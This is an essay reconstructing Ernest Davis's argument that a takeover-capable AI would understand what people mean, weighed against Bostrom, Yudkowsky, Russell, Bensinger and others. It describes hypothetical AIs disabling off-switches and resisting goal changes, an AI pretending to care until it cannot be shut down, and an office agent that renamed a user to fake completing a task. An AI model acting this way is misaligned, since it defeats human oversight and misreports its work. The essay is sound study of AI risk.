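# Ernest Davis's argument that an AI capable of takeover would understand what we mean

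## Davis and the disaster stories he was answering

Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, works on the difficult problem of giving machines common sense, the everyday knowledge of objects, people and motives that lets almost any adult see what a request implies. A guest asked to "put the kettle on" fills it with water first, though nobody mentioned water. In 2019 Davis applied this expertise to some researchers' fear of an AI takeover, in which a machine gains enough power that humans can no longer stop or correct it. Several of their best-known illustrations are stories in which an AI causes disaster by fulfilling the wording of a goal and not its intent. Davis replied that any AI comparable to a human would need common sense, and that an AI with common sense would see no point in behaving that way.

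Davis's reply, when applied to takeover, becomes an argument that a machine able to overpower humanity could not misread a simple request. This sharper version is partly a reconstruction, because Davis talked about human-like intelligence in general and doubted that intelligence would bring a machine that much power.

He made the remark by telephone on 9 August 2019 to Robert Long of AI Impacts, a research group that studies the long-term prospects of AI. The transcript, *Conversation with Ernie Davis* (AI Impacts, 2019), is short and informal, and in it Davis offers to send Long a book chapter that makes the case at length. The transcript is therefore better evidence of his views than of his strongest argument for them. Long (2019) explained that the conversation was one of a series with people who are relatively optimistic about advanced AI. AI Impacts approached Davis for his expertise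 and because he had written a critical review of *Superintelligence*, the 2014 book in which the philosopher Nick Bostrom set out the dangers of machines far cleverer than people. Davis had published *Representations of Commonsense Knowledge* in 1990. His next book, *Rebooting AI*, written with the psychologist Gary Marcus, was about to appear, and its website dates their collaboration to 2012.

### Where Davis saw the danger

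Davis put the chance that autonomous AI will be one of our major problems within the next two hundred years at less than one in a hundred. That estimate covers only machines that become a threat on their own. He thought there was a fairly large chance that people would deploy AI destructively and do serious harm with it.

Timing explains only part of Davis's low estimate. He said he would be surprised to see AI reach human levels across the board within fifty years, but the estimate covered two centuries. Long invited him to separate the odds that such machines arrive from the odds that they go wrong, and he never quite did. But unless he thought human-level AI was more than two centuries off, which he did not say, he must have expected it to behave tolerably, or at least to stay under control.

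The problems he called urgent were cybercrime, cyberterrorism, autonomous weapons, fake news and the poor security of internet-connected devices. An attacker might seize all the connected cars and use them as weapons. He also expected AIs to do the wrong thing through "sheer inadvertence and incompetent design", and he wanted their designers to plan for failure, as other engineers do. Marcus and Davis give examples in *Don’t trust AI until we build systems that earn trust*, a book extract in The Economist. Engineers who expect a lift to carry half a ton make sure it can carry five, and a bicycle has two brakes so that it can still stop if one fails. In *How to Build Artificial Intelligence We Can Trust*, Marcus and Davis (2019) pointed to AI failures that had already happened. Tesla cars had crashed into stopped vehicles while on Autopilot, and an Amazon face-recognition system had reported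 28 false matches when it compared all 535 members of Congress with police photographs.

On some points Davis was stricter than the people he criticised. He thought nobody should build robots that reproduce themselves cheaply, for the same reason nobody should have released rabbits in Australia. He also thought nobody should build a machine they have any reason to suspect is conscious.

Davis had two main disagreements with Bostrom and with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a theorist of AI risk, and to a lesser extent with the computer scientist Stuart Russell. The first was about how much power intelligence gives. Davis said they believed that "if you're smart enough you get to be God", and he countered that Neolithic villagers could easily kill a genius from 2019 who turned up among them. MIRI, Yudkowsky's institute, had objected to this kind of summary four years earlier in *Davis on AI capability and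 motivation*, on the grounds that Bostrom had never claimed a superintelligence would be omnipotent. The second disagreement was about what a very capable machine would choose to do, and here Davis brought up two stories, about paperclips and milk.

### The paperclip maker

The paperclip story comes from Bostrom's *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003), which defined a superintelligence as an intellect that vastly outperforms the best human brains in practically every field. Bostrom imagined a well-meaning team that builds one but makes a big mistake in designing its goal system, so that its top goal is to make paperclips. In later vocabulary, this is a final goal, something an agent pursues for its own sake, as most parents want their children to be well. The machine plans better than anyone who might oppose it, and it resists every attempt to change its goal because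 a version with a different goal would make fewer paperclips. So it converts first the Earth and then growing portions of space into paperclip factories.

In Bostrom's version, the fault lies in the goal that the designers installed, not in the machine's misreading of an order, although he ends the passage by warning us to be careful what we wish for. In *Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence*, Davis's (2014) review of Bostrom's book, somebody instead instructs the AI to make paperclips, and it turns the whole galaxy into them. The difference matters because a listener can misunderstand an instruction, but it is much less clear what it would mean for a machine to misunderstand its own final goal.

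One obvious fix is to ask for fewer paperclips, say a million. Bostrom considers this in *Superintelligence*, and a commentary from IEET, a think tank on the ethics of technology, goes through his reasoning. Bostrom argues that a rational agent would never be completely certain it had reached the target, since it might have miscounted. It would therefore keep making paperclips, or build an enormous computer to check its reasoning, to reduce a minute chance of error. The designers could instead let it stop at 95 per cent confidence. Bostrom's weaker reply to this is that nothing guarantees the machine will choose a way of reaching 95 per cent that a human would find natural.

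Davis responded similarly to Bostrom's example of a machine that turns the solar system into computing hardware to evaluate the Riemann hypothesis, an unproved conjecture with consequences for the distribution of prime numbers. The IEET commentator admits to not knowing what to make of all this, or how outlandish a possibility must be before one may ignore it. Davis was less troubled and advised against writing a program that acts as if it had "a blank check" to spend the world's resources on anything, including paperclips and mathematics.

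### Making people smile

Bostrom's other famous example concerns the means an AI might choose. He calls the problem perverse instantiation. Popular Science's *How To Create Super-Intelligent Machines That Won’t Kill Us* explains it as an AI discovering a way to satisfy its final goal that violates the intentions of the programmers who defined that goal.

In one disaster story, programmers give an AI the final goal of making us smile, expecting it to tell jokes. The AI finds jokes inefficient and instead paralyses everyone's facial muscles into a permanent smile. If the programmers forbid direct interference with facial muscles, the AI constantly stimulates the part of the brain that controls them. If they change the goal to making us happy, it implants electrodes in the pleasure centres of our brains and leaves them on. Designers can make these fixes while they are still planning, but *Superintelligence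 12*, a reading group's notes on the chapter, warns that "We don't get a second try" after a failure of this kind.

Bostrom traces the trouble to what programmers fail to imagine. People have filters, some innate and some learned, that keep most ways of reaching a goal from ever crossing their minds, and a programmer does not forbid what has never crossed his mind. The machine may have no such filters. (Bostrom adds that it may know quite well what the programmers meant.)

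Davis did not mention the smiles in the interview or in his review. But his co-author, Marcus, had told a very similar story in a 2012 *New Yorker* article, warning that an all-powerful computer programmed to maximise human pleasure "might consign us all to an intravenous dopamine drip". *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*, an essay hostile to all such disaster stories, quotes the warning. In a video for Big Think, Marcus also retold the paperclip story, in which the AI runs out of metal and turns to the small amount in human bodies, but said he did not think it a realistic terror.

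### The Outcome Pump

Yudkowsky's 2007 essay *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* is older than Bostrom's book and tells a stranger story. It puts the reader in a wheelchair outside a burning building with an elderly mother trapped inside. The reader has an Outcome Pump, a device containing a tiny time machine that keeps resetting time until a specified outcome occurs. If the user connects it to a coin, specifies heads and tosses the coin, it comes up heads. The user can also define a function that makes a reset less likely when the result is better, so that the device steers events towards results that score well.

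The Pump can't take instructions in English, so the user holds up a photograph of the mother's head and shoulders, has the device identify the rest of her body as whatever is attached to them, and sets it to favour futures in which she is far from the centre of the building. The gas main explodes and throws her shattered body into the air, quickly carrying it away from the centre. The device has an Emergency Regret Button, and any future in which the user presses it scores terribly, but a flaming beam crushes the user before they can press it.

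If the user forbids explosions, the mother falls out of a second-storey window and breaks her neck. Yudkowsky goes on to draft a mock-legal wish that excludes exploding the building, crumbling its walls so that it no longer has boundaries, and waiting until the fire is out for a rescue worker to carry out the body. He thinks the list would never end. We rule out the explosion because we foresee that it would kill the mother, and we do not want her dead. The Pump has no such standard and tracks only her distance from the building, so the user has to write down separately every verdict the standard would have given. The user also cares about more than her survival. He would rather she escaped unburned and without being terrified, he would let the family dog die to save her but would prefer not to, and the cases get harder and odder from there. Yudkowsky concludes that "There is no safe wish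 smaller than an entire human morality". He grants that the information needed to describe all these judgements is finite, but denies that it is small.

In a preface added in May 2024, Yudkowsky complained that people were misrepresenting the essay as proof that he and MIRI had once expected superintelligences to have great difficulty understanding or predicting human values. He called this plainly false. He said that the example is not about an AI, and that the essay concerns the algorithmic complexity of human values (roughly, the length of the shortest full description of them), which bears on what one would have to get a superintelligence to want. An author's account of his own work after seventeen years deserves some caution, but the original text largely supports him. The Pump is not sentient and does not interpret language, so the story contains no understanding that could fail. Davis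 did not mention the Pump, and his remark about common sense does not apply to it for the same reason. Where the essay discusses intelligent genies, Yudkowsky requires that they share the wisher's values, and he does not suggest that they would be unable to understand those values.

### Coffee, milk and the cat

Davis said that an AI with common sense would see no point in "committing mass murder to go fetch the milk", and he credited the example to Russell. Russell's robot usually fetches coffee, and it doesn't murder anyone. Davis was speaking off the cuff and probably had the coffee example in mind.

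Russell (2019) summarized the reasoning on a slide: "You can't fetch the coffee if you're dead." A robot with the objective of fetching coffee considers how it might fail, sees that somebody could switch it off, and therefore disables its off-switch. In slides from 2020, Russell had the robot go on to use a Taser. Nobody gave the robot a wish to survive; it tries to stay switched on because it can't fetch the coffee otherwise. Staying switched on is an instrumental goal, one that an agent pursues only because it helps with a final goal, as a commuter wants to catch the 8.15 only to get to work.

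None of these steps requires the robot to misunderstand the word "coffee" or the person who wants some. In a talk covered by Northeastern's *Building a better robot (that won’t feed you the cat)*, Russell described a different household robot, one looking after hungry children. The fridge is empty, so the robot cooks the family cat because it does not understand how nutritional value weighs against sentimental value. That robot lacks knowledge that any adult has, and Davis's answer applies to it directly. His answer fits the coffee robot less well, since that robot could know everything Davis knows about morality and everyday life and still have a reason to stop people from switching it off.

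Despite these differences, each goal leaves out most of what its author cares about. Russell (2022), in *If We Succeed*, blames the difficulty of specifying objectives completely and correctly. One goal uses distance from a burning building as a proxy for the mother being alive and unhurt, and another uses smiles as a proxy for whatever usually causes them. People often give each other instructions this incomplete with little harm, because the listener fills in what was left out.

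King Midas starved because his wish that everything he touched turn to gold was granted literally. Russell proposes building robots that are unsure what people want and learn it from them. He said in an article from the Future of Life Institute that such a robot would have told Midas he did not really want everything to be gold, maybe just a few choice objects. Davis found Russell's design "too clever by half". Yet he expected much the same advice from any machine intelligent enough to matter, because he thought nobody could build one without giving it common sense.

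## Why Davis thinks a dangerous AI must have common sense

Davis had given his reasons five years before the interview, in his review of *Superintelligence*. Bostrom thought it would be very hard to give a computer an ethical point of view, partly because any definition of a moral term must ultimately be expressed in a programming language and the contents of individual memory registers. To Davis, this sounded like the arguments people made in the 1960s against machine intelligence in general. Bostrom also cited the complexity of computer vision, but Davis pointed out that vision is a central problem of AI that must already be solved in Bostrom's scenario. On Davis's reading, Bostrom assumed that engineers would solve every hard problem in AI except how to give it the ethics that would keep us safe.

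Davis thought that understanding ethics as ordinary people do was one of AI's easier problems, and that a capable machine would have to do it anyway to follow a story. Bostrom also credits his superintelligence with "social manipulation superpowers". Davis argued that these require a good grasp of what people consider moral, because a manipulator who seems completely amoral is at a great disadvantage. He saw some truth in the idea, found in *The Lord of the Rings* and *Harry Potter*, that failing to understand people's moral standards is a strategic weakness. Sauron, for example, loses because it never occurs to him that anyone would want to destroy the Ring. Davis also argued that once an AI grasped human morality, engineers should have no great technical trouble making it behave accordingly.

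### Admirable dead people

Davis suggested that the designers choose a collection of admirable people, all of them dead, and instruct the AI not to do anything that these people "would have mostly seriously disapproved of". The AI would know all about them from reading their biographies on the web. They have to be dead because Bostrom would otherwise predict that the AI would manipulate their preferences until they approved of its plans. Davis liked the standard because it is easy to explain and resembles one of the ways people acquire their own moral sense. He also thought it solid enough that it was unlikely to lead to bizarre results.

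Davis meant this proposal as a minimum. It only had to stop the AI from exterminating or enslaving us, not guide everyday decisions or contribute to moral philosophy. He admitted that nobody could use it until AI had a very powerful understanding of the world, but said this was true of all Bostrom's solutions too.

Bostrom hoped that a superintelligence might find a better morality than ours. Davis thought this dangerous, because the machine might agree with the King of Brobdingnag in *Gulliver's Travels* that humans are "odious vermin" and replace us with a worthier species. He said he would feel safer with a machine guided by the morality of 2014, or even of 1700. When a critic objected that philosophers had failed to solve ethics in two thousand years, Davis answered in the AI Impacts interview that machines only need to understand ethics well enough not to do "spectacularly foolish and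 evil things".

### Where power comes in

In the interview, Davis was talking about any intelligence "in any way comparable to human", not specifically one able to seize power. The review comes closer to linking common sense with power, because it discusses manipulating people, which is one way to gain power.

Davis offered to send Long the chapter "Trust" from *Rebooting AI*, the book in which he and Marcus presented common sense as something engineers must supply if they want machines to be safe. Their January 2025 essay, *AI still lacks “common” sense, 70 years later*, quotes a passage from the book in which they wrote that common sense, together with cognitive models and tools for reasoning, can lead to deep understanding, which machines need before they can "reliably anticipate and evaluate the consequences of their own actions". They also argued that a machine with concepts such as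 time, space and causality could understand a general instruction not to injure people.

The publisher's description of the book credits Marcus and Davis with the view that we need not worry about "a future of machine overlords" if we are wise along the way. Marcus and Davis wrote that their biggest fear was "that our aspirations for AI will exceed our grasp", not that machines would turn us into paper clips. All of this is advice to engineers to make machines safer by giving them common sense. It does not follow that a machine without common sense could never take over.

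The AI researcher Richard Loosemore did draw that conclusion, some years before the interview. His essay *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation* responds to stories like Marcus's dopamine drip, which it describes as a "Nanny AI gone amok". Loosemore argued that a machine unable to tell pleasing people from drugging them would be just as confused about everything else, including how much current its own circuits could take and which end of a weapon to point at the enemy. If it had been that confused throughout its development, it would never have become powerful.

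He also had a theory of how such a machine would avoid mistakes. He pictured it weighing thousands of weak constraints at once, as people do when they recognise a scene, so that a plan that conflicted with many of them would immediately look wrong. This is one possible design, and engineers don't have to choose it.

Bostrom sometimes seemed to be describing the machine that Loosemore thought impossible. *Is Artificial Intelligence a Threat?*, an article on the website of CSER, a Cambridge centre that studies existential risk, reports his view that the danger comes from what the journalist calls "a powerful, wholly nonhuman agent that lacks common sense". But Bostrom wrote elsewhere that the machine may know quite well what its programmers meant, so he may have had in mind a machine that does not share our sense of what matters.

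### The argument in steps

Davis never set the takeover version out in order. With Loosemore's help, it goes like this:

1. An AI could take over only if it had common sense.
2. Common sense includes knowing what people mean when they ask for something.
3. An AI that knows what people mean will not carry out the disastrous reading of a request, or its designers can easily build it not to.

If all three are true, no machine capable of takeover will destroy us through a misunderstanding. Step 1 comes from Loosemore. Step 3 combines two of Davis's claims. In the interview he said that an AI with common sense "will realize" there is no point in making the world into paperclips, which suggests that understanding is enough. In the review he said only that understanding would make the engineering easy. Bostrom and Yudkowsky reply to step 3, but the argument also fails if a machine can take over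 without common sense, or can have common sense and still not know what we mean.

### Could a machine take over without common sense?

There is a fairly good case that an AI capable of takeover must have common sense. Bostrom's superintelligence has to outwit, in Davis's words, "the united efforts of eight billion people" who do not want to be enslaved. To do that, it must foresee who will notice its preparations and how they will respond, and an AI that kept getting ordinary life wrong would give itself away early.

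Marcus and Davis describe a small example in their 2025 essay. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon and elsewhere had built TheAgentCompany, a test in which AI agents do office work. One agent needed to question a particular colleague on the company's chat system and could not find that person. It renamed another user to the name it was looking for. Nobody need fear conquest by an agent that makes that kind of mistake, if it was a mistake. (The agent may have known perfectly well that it had the wrong person and taken the shortcut anyway.)

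But Marcus and Davis themselves collected evidence that great skill does not require common sense. They wrote about machines that master a closed task such as chess but, according to Shortform's summary of their book, have no awareness of the wider world. Software and machinery also follow rules, so it is easy to imagine a program that finds flaws in computer code better than any human but has no idea what a host means by "make yourself at home".

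A program that is skilled at hacking or engineering but lacks common sense could quite plausibly cause a catastrophe. A lasting takeover is less plausible, because people would unplug things, go back to paper and improvise, and the program would have to predict all this to prevent it.

Davis's warning about self-reproducing robots is harder to reconcile with step 1. He said that a device which copies itself cheaply and has no predators will spread whether or not it is clever, and that superintelligence would probably be a handicap because it would make the device harder to build. Rabbits spread across Australia without understanding the people there. If the robots multiplied faster than people could destroy them, people would be unable to stop machines that had no common sense. Davis said that such a device "gets to be a nuisance", so he may not have imagined it on that scale.

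Davis also mentioned cases in which people give an AI its power. Somebody might put an AI in charge of the electricity grid, so that nobody could switch it off without losing the grid as well. Malicious designers might build a machine that nobody can switch off. In neither case would the AI need much intelligence. According to Shortform, Marcus and Davis worried less about conquest by an evil AI than about people ceding power to unreliable systems that make mistakes no human would.

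So Davis's own examples show that step 1 is too strong. They don't refute the narrower claim that an AI needs common sense to take power *by outplanning people*. That claim applies to the paperclip maker, which gets its way by planning better than anyone who might oppose it, but not to the foolish machine that people put in charge of something vital. Such a machine could still cause a disaster through a simple misreading.

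### The genius in the Neolithic village

Davis had a separate reason to doubt takeover, which people easily confuse with this one. He used the villagers who kill the visiting genius to show that intelligence does not guarantee power. Step 1 is the claim that power requires a kind of intelligence. Both claims can be true, and a reader can accept either without the other.

In the review, Davis gave further reasons to doubt that intelligence brings power. Bostrom had noted that a comparatively small increase in brain size and complexity gave humans a spectacular gain in power over nature, and Davis replied that the much larger increase before it had no such effect. Bostrom compared a superintelligence among humans to a human among mice, and Davis asked what would happen if it were more like an elephant among mice. He added that running a machine ten times faster only saves time, since the slower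 machine can eventually do all the same things.

In a contest, however, the faster side doesn't wait for the slower one to catch up. *Comments on Ernest Davis’s comments on Bostrom’s Superintelligence*, an online reply, describes a hypothetical company with a potion that makes its employees work ten times as fast. According to the reply, the company would take over the world unless the potion leaked or a rival bought it.

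Long reminded Davis of another reply, that a modern person among the Romans could gain a lot of power just by knowing things they did not. A note to the transcript corrects this account. Rob Bensinger of MIRI had also allowed his time traveller to bring any 21st-century technologies they wanted, which would make gaining power considerably easier. An AI would not arrive with its own stock of advanced technology, but it would enter a world that, unlike a Neolithic village, already contains things it could operate from a distance.

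Davis also thought people could simply build in an off-switch. His review describes a device hidden inside the robot that cuts the power on a signal or, for "something more dramatic", sets off a small grenade. If he is right about this and about the village, takeover is unlikely however a machine interprets its instructions, so the common-sense argument matters most to people who think he is wrong about both.

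### Does common sense include knowing what people mean?

Common sense covers several kinds of knowledge, and a machine might have one without another. Some of Marcus and Davis's technical work is about how people reason about containers when they know few of the details. A machine could learn to reason this way and fill a kettle correctly without realising that its host wants tea.

In the stories that worry Bostrom, though, it is hard to see how the machine could be ignorant of what people want. The paperclip maker resists every attempt to change its goal, so it must expect people to try, which means it must know that they do not want a world made of paperclips. Foreseeing that people will resist a plan is nearly the same as knowing that nobody asked for it. This is the best support for step 2, and it explains why a machine clever enough to defeat us seems unlikely to be mistaken about whether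 we wanted to die.

Davis's argument shows only that a dangerous AI would have a rough understanding of what we mean. Suppose somebody tells a powerful AI to end road deaths. If it can predict human resistance, it will know not to kill all the drivers, but it may badly misjudge how much people would mind losing their cars. Russell's robot that cooks the cat makes a mistake of this size. Davis could fairly answer that he only promised to prevent spectacular evils, but a powerful enough machine could still do great harm through less spectacular misreadings.

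### How machines have done on common sense

When Davis gave the interview, he thought common sense was decades away. The main obstacles he listed were common sense itself, the meaning of language and of what a computer sees, and the lack of a good theory of learning. He did not think deep learning, which trains large neural networks on data, was likely to overcome them without "a major turnaround" in the field, and he expected the work to take decades more after that.

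AI systems beat one well-known test of common sense, the Winograd Schema Challenge, much sooner. A Winograd schema is a sentence containing a pronoun whose meaning can't be determined by grammar alone, such as "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big." People easily see that "it" means the trophy, and that it would mean the suitcase if "big" were changed to "small." Davis's list of his own publications, *Surveys and commentary*, includes papers on running the first contest of this kind in 2016. It also includes *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge*, which he wrote with Vid Kocijan, Marcus and two others and published in December 2023.

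Thirteen months later, Davis and Marcus still wrote that machines lacked common sense. In their 2025 essay they recalled testing the language model GPT-3 in 2020 and finding frequent, ludicrous misunderstandings of basic reality. Later models no longer made the same mistakes, but they made others. In Davis's own experiments, an OpenAI model answered as if an astronaut on the far side of the moon could see the Earth, and it confused the upswing of a pendulum with the downswing. In TheAgentCompany, the best system completed 24 per cent of 175 tasks. One agent, told to write its answers to "answer.docx", did not infer that this meant a Word document and filled the file with plain text.

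These results describe the models of 2024 and are a poor guide to those of late 2026. Mistakes about pendulums show a weak grasp of the physical world, but step 2 depends on understanding what people want. The Word document example is more relevant, since any office worker would have known what the request implied.

Machines have become much better at requests like that. Marcus and Davis's *Rebooting AI* gave the example of a search for the nearest department store that isn't Macy's, which tended to produce a list of Macy's stores. A 2026 retrospective on the book, on the website PrometheusRoot, says modern assistants handle this perfectly well. It adds that leading models solve graduate-level mathematics problems, write working code and keep track of hundreds of pages of text, but it still holds that they lack real understanding.

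In the interview, Davis had said he would be impressed by a program that could read a basic story, or watch a film, and answer questions about it. Keeping track of hundreds of pages goes well beyond a basic story. His fifty years run until 2069, so it is too early to say the forecast has failed. But his main reason for it has held up poorly, because deep learning went much further than he expected without the turnaround he thought it needed.

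If Marcus and Davis are right that these systems still lack common sense, then machines can write software and do advanced mathematics without it, and step 1 of Davis's argument looks weaker. If they are wrong, common sense arrived decades earlier than forecast, but it came along with technical skill, much as Loosemore would have expected. The second possibility now looks closer to the truth for the kind of common sense that matters here, knowing what a request implies. That supports Davis's argument, but only to a degree, because today's general-purpose models learned both common sense and technical skill from an enormous quantity of human writing, and a machine built some other way might have one without the other.

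Language models also complicate step 3. Davis expected engineers to "build in" common sense, and people who had done that would have a good idea of where to attach a moral rule. Language models instead acquired common sense through training, a route Marcus and Davis had dismissed.

Davis has not said much in public about takeover since. In *What has surprised me in computer technology*, Davis (2022) answered friends who claimed that anyone from 1980 or 1990 would think GPT-3 and its contemporaries were close to human-level intelligence. He thought his younger self would have been impressed, but would also have seen the weird failures and concluded that there was a long way to go. *Writings for a general audience* lists Davis's popular articles up to July 2025, and none of the titles since 2019 refers to takeover. Several of the articles, such as "Reports of the birth of AGI are greatly exaggerated",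 argue that AI can do less than people say.

Davis told Long that startling progress on understanding would shorten his timeline, "and that makes the problem harder". The remark is odd, because he thought understanding would keep machines from doing anything terrible. Perhaps he meant only that there would be less time to prepare. He would also reconsider his view if certain kinds of AI turned out to pursue malevolent aims or purposes of their own, which he thought wildly unlikely but not unimaginable.

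## The reply that a machine can understand us and not care

Davis said that an AI with common sense would see no point in turning the world into paperclips. But whether an action has a point depends on what somebody wants. A machine with common sense would know that a galaxy of paperclips is pointless to us, but if its final goal were to make paperclips, it would still have a reason to make them. In the same way, a burglar can understand that a family wants to keep its television and still steal it.

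Davis could fairly object that his machine, unlike a burglar, is fetching milk because somebody asked it to. If its final goal is to give people what they meant to ask for, mass murder would have no point for it. But this assumes the machine has the goal we were hoping it would have. Step 3 of the argument, that an AI which knows what people mean won't carry out the disastrous reading, therefore needs further support. Davis would have to show either that understanding what people mean brings the right goal with it or that designers can easily install that goal.

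### What Bostrom's machine knows

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom imagines a machine whose final goal is to make us happy. Instead of using electrodes, it copies our minds into a computer and replays one minute of drugged bliss for ever. Bostrom considers the objection that such a clever machine would surely understand that we hadn't meant this. He accepts that it may, but points out that its final goal is our happiness and that nobody gave it the goal of following its programmers' intentions. In a passage that IEET's commentator quotes, he concludes that "the AI will care about what we meant only instrumentally".

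A machine that didn't care what its programmers meant could still find out, and use that knowledge to pretend to care until it was too strong for them to shut it down or change its goal. Davis had argued that a good manipulator needs a good grasp of morality. Bostrom can agree, because in his scenario the machine's understanding of what we want is part of what makes it dangerous.

The same commentator complains that if an obedient machine and a pretender look the same for as long as anyone can check, good behaviour can't reassure us. That may be true of some machines, but it makes the worry very hard to test, so a lot depends on whether we had reason to expect a bad goal in the first place.

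Bostrom (2012) gave the general principle behind the story in *The Superintelligent Will*. His orthogonality thesis is that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. A very intelligent machine could therefore want nothing except to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay.

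The thesis draws some support from David Hume, who thought that beliefs never move anyone to act without some desire. On that view, a machine could believe that people would hate its plan and still have no motive to drop it. But Bostrom does not rely on Hume being right. Even if some moral beliefs do motivate whoever holds them, a strong enough desire for paperclips could outweigh them, or a machine could plan extremely well without ever forming such beliefs.

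Contraception is the usual example of understanding without caring. Matthew Barnett (2023), in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, quotes a version from a 2017 MIRI research agenda, in which people who learn that natural selection "intended" sex for reproduction do not then find contraceptives abhorrent. The example shows that a creature can learn what it was "for" and still want what it wanted before, although natural selection didn't really intend anything and couldn't inspect and correct its work as an engineer can.

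So Davis's claim in the interview that an AI "will realize" what we mean is not enough. But the orthogonality thesis is only about which machines are possible. Bostrom says in a footnote that it doesn't show how easy it would be to give a superintelligence a particular goal, and it doesn't show that a bad goal is likely either. It also doesn't address Davis's other claim, that understanding would make the engineering easy.

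### Why not tell it to do what we mean?

Rob Bensinger of MIRI took up that claim in a 2013 essay answering Loosemore. The essay is the source of a slogan people still use, "the genie knows, but doesn't care." The obvious fix is to tell the genie to do what we mean, since a genie clever enough to be dangerous is also able to follow that instruction.

Bensinger replied that this confuses the superintelligence with the seed AI, the early system that programmers write and that then improves itself into something far more capable. The programmers have to give the seed its goal while it is still too limited to understand them, so an instruction like "work out what we really want, then want that" has to go in as code. In the passage that Barnett quotes, Bensinger says "there's no ghost in the machine to know exactly what we mean". The programmers can only supply criteria that seem to them to pick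 out the right thing, and if the criteria are slightly off, the machine improves itself to pursue the wrong thing.

The machine will eventually understand the mistake, probably better than the programmers do. By then, like the paperclip maker, it has a reason to keep the goal it was given. Bostrom calls this motive goal-content integrity and expects it in almost any agent with lasting goals. He allows some exceptions, such as an agent whose final goal is to become more compassionate, or one that openly changes its goals to win others' trust. Neither exception helps much if the machine has no such goal and doesn't need our trust.

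Bensinger also doubted that meaning would be easier to program than morality. A machine may already need to know a lot about what people value to work out what "be friendly" requires, and if so, going through language only adds a step. Even "do what you're told" is difficult, because obeying responsibly means respecting aims that the speaker never mentions.

He expected capable machines to arrive before anyone had solved all this, because far more people were working on capability. Intelligence also helps with nearly every goal, so a machine with slightly faulty goals would still have reason to become smarter but not to become kinder.

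Bensinger is right that understanding comes too late to help if programmers must fix the machine's goal before it can understand them. It was natural to assume that order in 2013, but the order depends on how people build AI, and they later found a different way.

### Bensinger's answer to Davis

Bensinger applied the argument directly to Davis in a reply that MIRI published on 6 February 2015. He thought Davis's review was one of the more substantive critiques he had seen. His central objection was that a machine could understand human morality without being moral, much as we can understand what motivates a stranger without coming to want the same things.

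Davis had also asked why engineers should be able to solve computer vision but not ethics. Bensinger answered that they might not need to solve vision. They could build a blind AI that was good at research and have it solve vision for them. They couldn't safely hand over ethics in the same way, because they would already have to know that the machine was giving them an honest answer.

He added that it is much easier to tell whether a program is improving at vision than at ethics. Anyone can check whether it has found the cat in a picture, but people disagree about ethical questions and the theories behind them. A system can also fail at ethics without being any less powerful, which seems the strongest of these points. A robot that can't see will bump into things until somebody fixes it, but one with a subtly wrong idea of human welfare might work very well for years.

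Bensinger used Gandhi as his example of Davis's dead people. Suppose we want an AI to do what Gandhi would have wanted. If we write that into the seed, we depend on our own attempts to define "Gandhi" and "preference" in code. If we wait until the machine is clever enough to work them out, we need something else to keep it safe in the meantime. MIRI's article nevertheless calls the use of the dead interesting, and points out that Bostrom also wanted to tie a machine's values to something fixed at a particular time, so that the machine couldn't alter them. They disagreed about how to get the standard into the machine, and Davis had conceded that nobody could use his until AI understood the world very well.

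### When training replaces programming

Developers train a modern language model by adjusting enormous numbers of internal values until its behaviour scores well, rather than by writing a list of goals into it. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, restated the argument as it applies to these systems in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025), they conclude that by default we would lose control of any superhuman AI we built.

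The relevant chapter is called "You Don't Get What You Train For". Soares explained the idea on the podcast Clearer Thinking with an analogy to food. Our ancestors' taste for sugar and fat led them to eat healthily, given the food available. But that taste only roughly matched what was good for them, and technology turned a small mismatch into a large one by producing foods like Oreos. Soares expects something similar of an AI that is helpful today. What it actually wants may lead it to help us only while its options are limited.

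A page on the book's website that begins *If AIs are trained on human data …* considers whether learning from human writing would make a difference and answers, "Yes, but this doesn't help much." It compares the effect to correcting the typos of monkeys at typewriters, which would make them astronomically more likely to produce the first act of *Hamlet*, though they still wouldn't do it. *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, on the same site, describes caring about us in the right way as a narrow target and guesses that AIs won't pick up preferences just because their training data mentions the concepts.

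The monkey analogy shows that odds can improve greatly and still be hopeless, but not that they are hopeless here. Monkeys type at random, while developers reward a model for coming closer to what they want and can look at the result and try again. Yudkowsky and Soares must also claim that such corrections will leave a mismatch big enough to matter, and the food analogy supports that claim better.

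In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, however, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith points out a weakness in the comparison with evolution. Natural selection could never have made humans aim directly for genetic fitness, because until recently no human had the concept. AIs will plausibly have concepts such as honesty and helpfulness much earlier in their development. Carlsmith grants that a machine can have a concept without being moved by it, but he thinks having it so early makes it more likely that training will base the machine's motives on it.

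### Can a machine want paperclips without asking why?

Some philosophers doubt that understanding and goals are as independent as Bostrom supposes. Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, asks what the paperclip maker should count as a paperclip: staples, clips 20 nanometres long, or ordinary clips that will never hold any paper because the machine has turned all the paper and all the people into clips. If a paperclip must have some chance of being useful, the paperclip maker is much less threatening. Programmers couldn't settle every such question in advance, so the machine would have to learn what its final goal was.

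Learning a final goal raises a puzzle that Petersen traces back to Hume. The machine needs a standard for telling when it has got the goal right, and then meeting that standard looks like its real final goal. Petersen answers that people learn final goals anyway. When Scrooge comes to prefer good cheer to money, we think he has improved his goals, not swapped one for another at random. Petersen suggests that people do this by fitting a vague goal together with everything else they believe and want.

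A machine doing the same would see no sharp line between itself and its predecessors or successors, because it could copy and rewrite itself. Its first predecessors are the people who designed it. So to find out what its goal is, it would ask why they wanted paperclips, and since no sharp line separates them from other people either, it would end up considering everyone's goals.

The machine needn't ask its designers to answer the questions about staples, though they are good questions. A program that has learned to recognise paperclips from photographs already accepts some objects and rejects others, and it might never get any other definition. The claim that the machine should adopt its designers' goals is weaker still. An agent has a reason to want its successors to share its goals, because they will then carry them out. It has no similar reason to take on its predecessors' goals, as suggested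 by how little we worry about doing what evolution shaped us to do. Petersen himself put the chance that superintelligences would automatically be ethical at only about 30 per cent. He also admitted that his argument might not apply to a goal simple enough to specify completely, such as making clips of a certain alloy, shape and size.

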